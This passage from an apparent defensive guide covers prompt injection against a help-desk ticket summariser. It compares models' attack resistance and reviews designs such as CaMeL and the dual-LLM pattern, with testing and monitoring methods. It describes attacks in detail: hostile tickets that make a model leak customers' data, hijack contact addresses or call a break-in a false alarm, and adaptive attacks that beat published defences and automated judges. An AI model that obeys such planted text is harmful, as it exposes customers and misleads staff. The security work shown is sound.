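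Attack success rates can vary greatly with the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 would be practically certain. The lower rate suggests that the model resists repeated attempts in some scenarios and fails quickly in others, so an average can hide a ticket type on which it fails nearly every time.

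The clearest evidence that Gemini 4 isn't immune to prompt injection comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which the company calls the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Its tasks are long pieces of office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and the attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

Few of these tests resemble ticket summarisation. In tests of browsing, coding and operating a computer, an attack usually counts as successful only if the agent does something it shouldn't. The contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows that Anthropic's card for its current models also puts prompt injection under "agentic systems". The summary levels of LLMail-Inject are closer to ticket summarisation in what the model reads and is asked to write. HiddenLayer's benchmark measures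 a more relevant harm, since it includes attempts to make a model misreport its source.

A company considering Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 should look up the figures for the exact version it would use, and check how many attempts the attacker had and whether extra safeguards were on. An older model's score is a poor substitute. Shi and colleagues tested successive Gemini models from early 2024 and found that more capable ones were sometimes easier to attack, because they followed instructions more faithfully.

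### Comparing two candidates

Published scores can narrow the choice to two or three models, but the company has to compare those on its own kind of tickets. It should give each model the same tickets and the same 600 tokens of instructions, in the layout that model's provider recommends. It should leave cleaning on, as it will be in use, but turn detectors off because they would hide differences between the models.

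Most of the test tickets should be honest, and they should include the kinds that defensive training may have spoiled:

- threads in which the most important fact comes in the last comment
- bug reports with commands, logs and words such as "override"
- reports about AI software that quote instructions to a model

Staff can list the facts each summary needs, then count the missing and wrong ones without knowing which model wrote the summary. Running each long thread twice, once with the key fact near the beginning and once with it near the end, would show whether a model has the position bias that Li and colleagues found.

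Empty answers should be counted separately. Reco, a security vendor, found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly the same safety score, but Fable 5 returned nothing in 61% of the tests, while Opus 4.8 did so in 1% and usually explained what it had refused. Both responses defeat the attack, but for a help desk, an explanation is more useful to the person reading the ticket, while an empty answer is easier for software to recognise. Reco's figures come from security tests, so they don't show how often either model returns nothing for a ticket that contains no attack.

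The company should count a hostile ticket as a success for the attacker if the summary plays down an outage, leaves out a fact or gives the ticket undeserved priority. It should compare the models ticket by ticket. Suppose the models give different results on ten hostile tickets, with model A failing on eight and model B on two. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the company would need to test more tickets before paying extra for model B.

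The extra cost depends heavily on the length of the prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A 100-word summary takes about 133 tokens, so 60,000 summaries take about 8 million output tokens. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model at a tenth of its price.

| Prompt | Fable 5.2, per month | Cheaper model, per month |
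|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens, with ten old tickets | $2,720 | $272 |
| 1,000 tokens, new ticket only | $800 | $80 |

If the model reasons before answering, its reasoning tokens normally count as output. An average of 500 per ticket would add $1,200 a month for Fable 5.2, more than the total cost of the shorter prompts.

If hostile tickets succeed 2% of the time against the expensive model and 18% against the cheap one, and six arrive each month, the expensive model prevents about one successful attack a month (6 × 0.16 = 0.96). With short prompts and no reasoning, it costs $720 a month more. That is well worth paying to stop an attack that would have hidden a break-in at a customer's account, but not one that would have moved an impatient reporter up the queue. Better summaries of the other 59,994 tickets could easily be worth more than preventing either attack.

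A model's conditions of use can rule it out whatever its scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the service automatically passes many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Tickets reporting break-ins or malware could be flagged, so a less capable model might summarise the tickets where manipulation would do most harm. The company should include such tickets in its comparison and also test the replacement model. Fable 5.2 also requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring, which some customers' contracts may forbid.

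## Limiting what the model and its summary can do

Even a well-trained model follows some planted instructions, and the damage then depends on what the model can access. David C advises builders to judge each tool by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to it, and to rely mainly on safeguards written in ordinary code. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing.

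### Giving the model the reporter's privileges

A reporter at the hypothetical company can read and comment on their own tickets and read the public help pages. They can't read other customers' tickets, set a priority or send email in the company's name, so under the rule a model that reads their ticket shouldn't be able to either. The company's present design breaks the rule by giving the model ten old tickets and letting it suggest a priority. The old tickets also make the rule stricter, because the prompt can then contain text from up to eleven parties, and the model should have only the privileges they all share, which are little more than reading the help pages.

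Taken literally, the rule would even stop the model from filling in the internal summary field, because reporters can't write to it. A workable reading is that the summary should have the same standing as a reporter's comment. Before connecting the summary field to a business rule, the company can ask whether it would let a reporter's comment trigger that rule. It might let a comment reopen a ticket, but it wouldn't let one approve a refund.

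Many assistants instead run with the permissions of the employee who uses them, as in the attack on Jira Service Management. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats the user's permissions as an upper limit and recommends reducing the assistant's further wherever possible. A summariser can work with almost no permissions. The company's software can fetch the ticket, pass the text to the model and save the summary, so the model needs no database account. If the model has to look things up, the software can give it a read-only login that covers only the customer whose ticket is open, and the database will refuse any other request. The software should identify the customer from the signed-in account, because a customer number typed in the ticket might be someone else's.

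An assistant that staff use for many jobs needs more tools, but not all at once. NCC Group, a security consultancy, recommends changing the functions available to a model according to the data it is reading. For example, the software could withdraw the assistant's email tool for the rest of the session once it opens a ticket.

### Keeping tickets away from the model that plans

Withdrawing tools rules out some useful requests. If an employee asks an assistant to summarise ticket 4182 and email the summary to the customer's account manager, something has to read the ticket before the email goes out. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing such work between two models:

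1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and can make tool calls, but never sees the ticket.
2. It asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the ticket.
3. Ordinary software stores the summary and gives the privileged model only a label for it, such as `$summary`.
4. The privileged model requests an email with `$summary` as the body, and the software inserts the text as it sends the email.

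An instruction in the ticket can change the summary, but it can't add a tool call, because the model that makes tool calls never reads it.

An attacker can still change the values inside the tool calls. Suppose the employee asks for the summary to be emailed to a colleague whose address is in the ticket. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hostile ticket can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planned email then goes to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw in his design.

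The body of a message can leak data too. In a machine-checked example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a hostile email makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the planned program then sends. In that example, tags that record the source of each piece of data prevent the leak, however the quarantined model behaves.

### How CaMeL tracks each value

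CaMeL, the system that the DeepMind researchers built with colleagues at ETH Zurich, adds such tags. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the policies are ordinary Python functions that the interpreter evaluates at each tool call. For the employee's request, the program might look like this:

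```
ticket = get_ticket(4182)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this ticket", ticket)
manager = get_account_manager(4182)
send_email(recipient=manager, body=summary)
```

The interpreter would keep a record along these lines:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket` | The reporter | The reporter, support staff, the account manager |
| `summary` | The reporter, through the quarantined model | The same people |
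| `manager` | The company's customer database | Support staff, the account manager |

Suppose the policy allows an email only if the address comes from a trusted source and the recipient is permitted to read the body. This email meets both conditions. If the program had taken the address from the ticket, the interpreter would have blocked the email or asked the employee to approve it.

The list of permitted readers shrinks when a value draws on several documents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule, which for a summary of two tickets is:

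readers(summary) = readers(new ticket) ∩ readers(old ticket)

If customer A and the support staff may read the new ticket, and customer B and the support staff may read the old one, only the support staff may read a summary of both. The software would therefore block a reply to customer A that included the summary, even if no detector had flagged anything.

Willison also notes that the quarantined model has the easier job, so it could be a small model on the company's own machines, and the provider of the planning model would never receive customers' text. That would suit a company whose contracts forbid outside data retention, if the small model's summaries are good enough.

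### What CaMeL costs, and where it leaks

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) cite these figures from the CaMeL paper in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and add that the system used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

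Other tests have found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL through an adapter in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks with five models. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used different tasks and setups, so they don't give a single figure for CaMeL, but a 7-point drop looks like the low end of the range.

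Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a ticket shows that the fault is in another product, an ordinary agent can look up that product, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it.

A plain summariser should avoid nearly all of this overhead, because it takes the same steps every time. The company's programmers can write those steps once as ordinary code and leave out the privileged model. CaMeL makes more sense for an assistant that takes open-ended requests from staff.

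An attacker can't add a step to the program but may be able to choose which of its existing steps run. If the program calls an engineer whenever the quarantined model reports an outage, a false report will trigger a call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and finds that additional defences don't stop all of it. The tags can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets a ticket to "routine" and changes it to "urgent" only if the ticket mentions an outage. If the ticket doesn't mention one, the change never runs, so "routine" keeps its trusted tag even though the reporter's text determined the value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this flaw in CaMeL's tracking.

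The gap most likely to affect a help desk occurs when one agent passes a summary to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

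The researchers' remedy is to send the request and the data separately, so the second planning model never reads the data. On a benchmark with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the remedy. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks might succeed more often. The hypothetical company's saved summaries also need to be sent separately from the request whenever a later model reads them.

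Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe object that researchers have tested such systems mostly on fixed attacks, which also made many detectors and trained models look strong. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules written partly by a model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack, which was disguised to get the rules loosened, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. These results are only mildly encouraging, because the disguise may have made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. The agent was also a small model, and it completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it.

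### Simpler patterns for a fixed job

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs. Three are Willison's pair of models, CaMeL's program and the separate processing of each document. The other three are easy to adapt to a help desk. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | Use in a ticket pipeline | What a hostile ticket can still do |
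|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a help article from an approved list, and software fetches it | Get the wrong article picked |
| Plan, then execute | Software fixes the list of tool calls before any model reads the ticket | Change the text that goes into a planned call |
| Context minimisation | One model call turns the ticket into fields, and the call that suggests next steps receives only the fields | Put false values in the fields |

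Their case study of a résumé screener describes a stricter way to write summaries. A model that has read none of the résumés writes a sentence with blanks, and quarantined models fill them in. The company could write its own template, such as "[Product] has shown [type of fault] since [date], affecting [number] users." A hostile ticket could inflate the number of users but couldn't add a sentence. The template would work well for routine faults, but staff probably need the most help with unusual ones, which it would handle badly. It therefore suits a line at the top of the page better than the whole summary.

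### Restricting the output

Several providers can force a model's answer into a set format, by allowing only tokens that fit it. The company can therefore list the permitted values for priority, product and type of fault, and have software reject anything else. This also limits how much stolen data a field can carry. Four priorities and twelve types of fault give 48 combinations, so the two fields together carry at most:

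log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 bits per ticket

Leaking a 128-bit secret key this way would take at least 23 tickets, and the attacker would need to see the fields. In free text, the same key fits into 32 characters.

The company can let the model raise a ticket's priority above the level set by fixed rules but never lower it below that level, because setting a priority too low does more harm than setting it too high. A daily cap on how many tickets the model can move up would protect the engineers from being overwhelmed by false emergencies.

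The software should display the free-text part of the summary as plain text, so that it can't leak data through an image or a link. It should also remove characters that don't print, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn can carry data past a careful reader. Web addresses should be deleted from the summary too, since an employee who needs one can open the ticket. The page can still link to related tickets if the software builds the links from ticket numbers in the company's database.

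No refund, reply or account change should follow automatically from the summary. Software that needs to act without waiting for a person can use facts the reporter didn't write, such as the customer's contract or the company's own monitoring data.

### Asking a person to approve

For actions that the company still wants the model to be able to take, the usual safeguard is an employee's approval. CSC, the Isle of Man government's cyber security centre, recommends it for external emails, changes to access permissions and data sharing. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot Chat makes read-only tool calls by itself in Visual Studio Code and asks the user to approve the others.

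Approval works only if the reviewer notices the bad request among the good ones. If the hypothetical company's staff approved a drafted reply to every ticket, one draft in 10,000 would answer a hostile ticket. An employee who approved 200 drafts a day would see a reply to a hostile ticket about once every 50 working days. Reviewers who rarely see a bad request tend to start approving without looking, which researchers call confirmation fatigue. Expertise gives only partial protection. Willison recalls that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite studies in which people ignored notices that annoyed them and in which lay people relied too much on a computer's advice.

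These reasons for doubt don't show how many bad actions reviewers catch. Kolluri and colleagues don't measure that either, because their main experiment assumes that a person would stop every harmful call. It measures how often an agent has to request approval. Their simplest agent requests it before every consequential action. A second agent tracks the source of its data and requests approval only when an action breaks a policy. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system, also hides untrusted text from the planning model until the agent chooses to read it, after which more actions need approval. Their own system, Prudentia, tells the agent about the policies so that it can take them into account when planning. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

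| Agent | Approvals needed for all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks every time | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Tracks sources | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Fewer requests should let reviewers give each one more attention, although the study didn't test this. In another test, instructions planted in the text of GitLab issues diverted a simple agent from its task in 14.6% to 29.2% of cases, depending on the model. They never diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. However, the user had asked only for a comment or an upvote, so the agent could do the job without reading the issue, whereas a summariser has to read it.

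Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. However, one careless click then approves everything in the document. To endorse a ticket properly, the employee would have to read the full text, which is the work the summariser was meant to save.

If the model writes the description on the approval screen, a hostile ticket may be able to change that description too. Software should instead show the employee the actual recipient, the exact text, and the old and new values of any field that will change, along with the source of each. For a new contact address, confirming the change with the customer through the old address gives much better protection than an approval button.

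### Why the wording stays exposed

The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes from its scope attacks whose only product is text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a poisoned document that leads to a misleading summary, and expect the problem to grow as people act on more text written by models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise conclude that a hostile email can still determine what a quarantined model writes, even though the model can't send anything.

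A summary has to depend on the ticket, so no design can remove the ticket's influence on it. CaMeL's tags can record that a sentence came from a reporter's text, but not whether the sentence describes that text fairly.

CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what the user finally sees, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers this a gap for companies. In its example, a PDF contains a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address, and the summary repeats the line to an employee, who may obey it. The paper proposes auditing every output before display. This could catch a stray instruction or an unfamiliar address, but it would be much less likely to catch a summary that calls a serious fault minor, since honest summaries of minor faults look the same. Comparing the summary with the ticket might work better, but a model making the comparison would also have to read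 the hostile text.

The company can at least avoid relying on the model for the most dangerous statements. The page should use database fields to show whether a colleague has verified the customer's identity, approved a refund or closed the case, with a fixed note that the summary is based on the reporter's text and doesn't confirm any of these.

### One ticket in two builds

Suppose a customer's administrator reports that a stranger has logged in to their account. The intruder also controls one of the customer's mailboxes and uses it to add a comment to the ticket, telling the model to collect other customers' details, replace the account's contact address and describe the break-in as a false alarm. Assume every earlier defence fails and the model follows all three instructions as far as it can.

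In one build, the model is an agent with a support engineer's permissions. In the other, ordinary code gives the model only this ticket, and the model returns a few fixed fields and a plain-text summary.

| | Broad access | No tools |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can read | All customer accounts and 1.44 million old tickets | This ticket |
| Other customers' details | The model searches for them and posts them as a comment that the intruder can read | The prompt contains none, and the model can't search |
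| Contact address | The model replaces it, so password resets go to the intruder | Nothing changes |
| "False alarm" | The summary repeats it, and the model closes the ticket | The summary repeats it, but the ticket stays open at the priority that a fixed rule gives to break-ins |
| Worst outcome | Many customers' data leaks, and the intruder takes over the account | An employee believes the summary and closes the ticket, so the intruder keeps their access |

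Removing the model's tools protects every other customer, but it does much less for the one who reported the break-in, because an employee who trusts the summary can still finish the attack by hand. For that customer, this could be almost as bad as the model finishing the attack with its tools.

The company can reduce the remaining risk by not summarising reports of break-ins at all. Ordinary code must identify these tickets, because an intruder's comment could change the model's decision. The code can mark a ticket when the reporter chooses "security" on the form or when any message mentions a break-in, and later comments should be able to add the mark but not remove it. If the code marks 1% of tickets, or 600 a month, and each takes five minutes to read in full, staff will spend 50 hours a month reading them.

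## Testing the pipeline and watching it in use

The defences in a pipeline can interfere with one another. A cleaning step might delete the marks around a ticket, or a detector might hide a new model's weaknesses until an attack gets past the detector. The hypothetical company should therefore test a complete copy of its pipeline, from the support address to the page that staff see. The copy needs an archive of invented tickets and a web server that records any request the output triggers.

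### Defining a successful attack

Most published tests count an attack as successful if an agent makes a tool call that its user didn't want. A summariser without tools would pass nearly all of them, however misleading its summaries were. The company needs a definition of success for each harm in its inventory:

| Harm | The attack succeeds if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The pipeline does anything outside a fixed list | Code compares the logs with the list |
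| Leak | Details from another customer's test ticket appear in the output or in a web request | Code searches for marker strings, and staff look for the same facts in other words |
| Changed priority | The hostile version of a ticket gets a different priority from the clean version | Code compares the two |
| Materially false summary | Someone who read only the summary would handle the ticket differently from someone who read the ticket | Two employees judge each summary without knowing which version it came from |

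If the model requests a forbidden action and the software blocks it, the company should count that separately. The request does no damage, but it means the model followed the planted text.

Searching only for marker strings can miss leaks. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested ways of protecting secrets in a chatbot's system prompt. With a filter written in ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt, they recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But they counted a leak only if such text appeared word for word, which is what the filter blocks, so an answer that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the filter and not been counted. The filter takes few resources and is worth having, but the perfect score is weak evidence about leaks in other forms.

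Each hostile test ticket should have a clean copy that is identical except for the planted text. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the company should run the clean version twice. Suppose the priority differs between the two clean runs for 3 tickets in 100, and between the clean and hostile runs for 11. The planted text probably explains only about 8 of those 11 changes. The company should also run each hostile version several times, because an attack that works once may fail the next time.

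Human reviewers should decide whether a summary is materially false, at least for a sample large enough to check an automated judge. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks can fool automated judges. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Choosing the test tickets

Public test sets save work. The published LLMail-Inject attacks suit a summariser better than AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ASB, which test tool calls, or WASP, which tests agents that use websites.

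Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) released software for 41 scenarios from a public competition with their paper *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. A help desk could suffer almost the same harm if a summary left out an urgent ticket. The release includes 95 successful attacks on an open Qwen model, but none worked on any of the closed commercial models, so a pipeline's resistance to them is weak evidence that it is secure.

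A model may resist an attack because it recognises a dangerous request, even if it would obey a harmless one in the same place. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their attackers harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor. The company can write test tickets that ask for an irrelevant word in the summary, which are safe to create and easy to score. They don't replace test tickets that play down an outage.

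The test should also measure how much the defences reduce the summariser's usefulness. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report three rates in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*: how often attacks succeed, how often the agent still completes its user's task under attack, and how often it completes tasks when there is no attack. The two completion rates are needed because a summariser that always returned nothing would resist every attack without completing any tasks.

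Legitimate tickets that contain many commands need their own score. Suppose the company tests 400 legitimate tickets, half of them bug reports with commands and logs. If the pipeline spoils the summaries of 2% of the ordinary tickets and 9% of the bug reports, the average of 5.5% doesn't show that most of the errors are in the bug reports.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Shi and colleagues tried eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods to find out how much tests with fixed attacks can mislead. They first developed attacks on the unprotected model and replayed them against each defence, then developed new attacks with the defence in place. These adaptive attacks matched or beat the fixed ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method. The table gives the highest success rate among the three methods.

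| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Description and examples of attacks, before the outside text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the outside text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model reviews the text and its own answer | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Judge that sees the outside text and the answer | 68.2% | 14.8% |
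| Judge that sees the user's request and the answer | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Fixed attacks did better in the other eight combinations. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences disrupt the program that refines the attack but remain weak against attacks developed elsewhere. A tester should therefore use both kinds of attack and judge the defence by the worse result.

The judge in the last row of the table never reads the outside text, so an attacker can't easily give it instructions, and even adaptive attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. It would be less useful for ticket summaries, because it could detect an answer that wasn't a summary but couldn't check whether a summary fairly represented a ticket it hadn't read.

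Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, attacked 12 published defences. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. Ten target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
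|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Optimised wording in the prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | Detector | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Over 90% |
| Google's Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% |
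| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively beat the defences in all of the selected scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

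These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Nor can they be used to predict how often a single hostile ticket would succeed, because the attackers could try many times and the search program received the detectors' confidence scores, which a help desk would never show a reporter. But the results are strong evidence that a low score on fixed attacks is no assurance that a defence will stop someone with time and feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Unlike CaMeL, none of the 12 defences restricts the model's permissions from outside.

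### Better results in 2026

RETA, a method developed by He and colleagues, trains a model to check whether each action follows from its user's request. Like PIPETTE, it also rewards the program that generates the training attacks for finding varied techniques. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one small model trained this way and 3.75% against another, and none exceeded 10%. The other defences in the study did much worse. On the first model, their worst results averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

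Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected as vulnerable. The small sample also limits what they can claim for RETA. If an attack succeeds on 3 of 40 cases, its true success rate on such cases could plausibly be as high as 18%.

OpenAI tried a similar idea on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack others and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's measured robustness depends heavily on the test. It resisted every attack that people had written for an earlier competition. In scenarios that neither model had trained on, GPT-Red's new attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, though a different attacker might do better because GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks. On the strongest attacks and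 unfamiliar types of task that the researchers had held back, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, but errors in the test data lowered some of these scores.

Newer models resist prompt injection better than the 2025 models did. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that the competition's attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

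Sixteen cooperating AI agents then wrote new attacks for 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every try when Gemini 4 Argon ran the attacking agents.

| Model under attack | First 150 tries | All 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

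The Gemini models ran without the extra protections Google normally adds, so the figures apply to the models rather than Google's products. The attacks targeted tool calls, so the figures also don't show how often such an attacker could distort a summary.

When three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, none succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 tries. A company that tests its pipeline with a cheap attacking model could get a perfect score only because the attacker was weak. It should use the strongest model available, have people attack the pipeline as well, and tell them how every defence works.

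### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual convention is to accept any rate that would produce the result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. The clean test is therefore compatible with a success rate of 1%, and at that rate 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. To be confident that the chance over 100 attempts is below 5%, the company would need about 5,800 test attempts without a success.

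Test attempts are rarely independent. If the company makes its 300 hostile tickets by rewording 12 basic attacks, they may provide little more information than 12 independent attempts. If none of 12 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%. The company therefore learns more by adding new kinds of attack than by rewording the old ones.

Some situations are much harder to attack than others, so real attempts aren't independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for a hundred would have been about 99%. In the competition, Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts but failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The company should therefore report results for each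 type of ticket.

Learning has the opposite effect, because each failure can improve the next attempt. Wallace and colleagues found that, given the same number of tries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could see the results of earlier tries than when it made each one separately. The advantage grew with the number of tries. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 tries in 35% of scenarios when the attacker couldn't carry successful strategies from one scenario to the next, and in 5% when it could.

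Attackers may also make almost no visible progress before they succeed. Deep and colleagues found this with five defences that relied on a model to recognise or resist the attack. No defence lost all its secrets in the first 250 attacks, but in longer tests all five broke suddenly, after roughly 390 to 2,770 attacks. A program made these attacks directly through a chat window and saw every reply, so they would be harder to carry out through tickets. Even so, the company can't assume that a defence that holds in a short test will hold in a longer one.

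An honest test report would give the score and describe who or what attacked the pipeline, how many attempts they made, what feedback they got and which defences they knew about.

### What to log

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model receives and writes, as well as its tool calls. For the hypothetical company, this takes little space. Its prompts contain 300 million tokens a month, or about 1.2 gigabytes of plain text. For each summary, the log should include:

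- the complete prompt and answer, with the exact versions of the model, the instructions and the settings
- the identity of every ticket and document in the prompt
- the text that cleaning removed, and each detector's score
- every action the model requested, including those the software blocked
- later changes to the summary or priority, and who made them

The logs contain customers' private data, so the company needs to limit access and set a deletion date. They also contain every hostile ticket in full, so staff should handle them with the same care as a flagged ticket.

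### Signs of an attack in progress

Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so David C suggests watching for failed calls to tools and other software. A plain summariser makes no such calls, but it can fail by returning an answer in the wrong format, a web address, a value that isn't on the permitted list, or nothing. A single failure is usually an ordinary error. Several from one account in a day, on tickets that differ only slightly, deserve a person's attention.

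Changes across the whole system can reveal attacks that look harmless in individual tickets. The average old ticket appears in about 0.4 prompts a month, so the company could set an alert for any that appears in more than 50. Most alerts will come from tickets about common faults, but a reviewer can check the text once and then approve it. The company can also watch for tickets where the model's suggested priority is far from the one that fixed rules would give.

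Monitoring may show no sign of an attack until it succeeds. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran an office vending machine, then got the real agent to cut the price of an item to 50 cents. An attacker who practised on their own copy of the support software would likewise send the company only the finished ticket.

### Comparing summaries with their tickets

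Each month, the company could have staff compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the full tickets, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. If three summaries contain a material error, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, or 600 bad summaries a month, with a plausible range of about 120 to 1,700. The check would show whether quality is getting much worse, but it would hardly ever catch an attack. If six of the 60,000 tickets were hostile, the sample would have about a 3% chance of including any of them.

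A second sample should therefore come from tickets where an attack is more likely or would do more harm, such as those with hidden text, a sudden change of priority or a detector score just below the threshold. A button for reporting wrong summaries would add cases that neither sample covers. Staff who have just resolved a ticket are best placed to notice that its summary was wrong.

### Retesting

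The company should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the search, the cleaning program or anything that reads the output. These tests should include every attack that has ever worked. Where the provider allows it, the company should also pin the exact model version so that it can test each update before using it.

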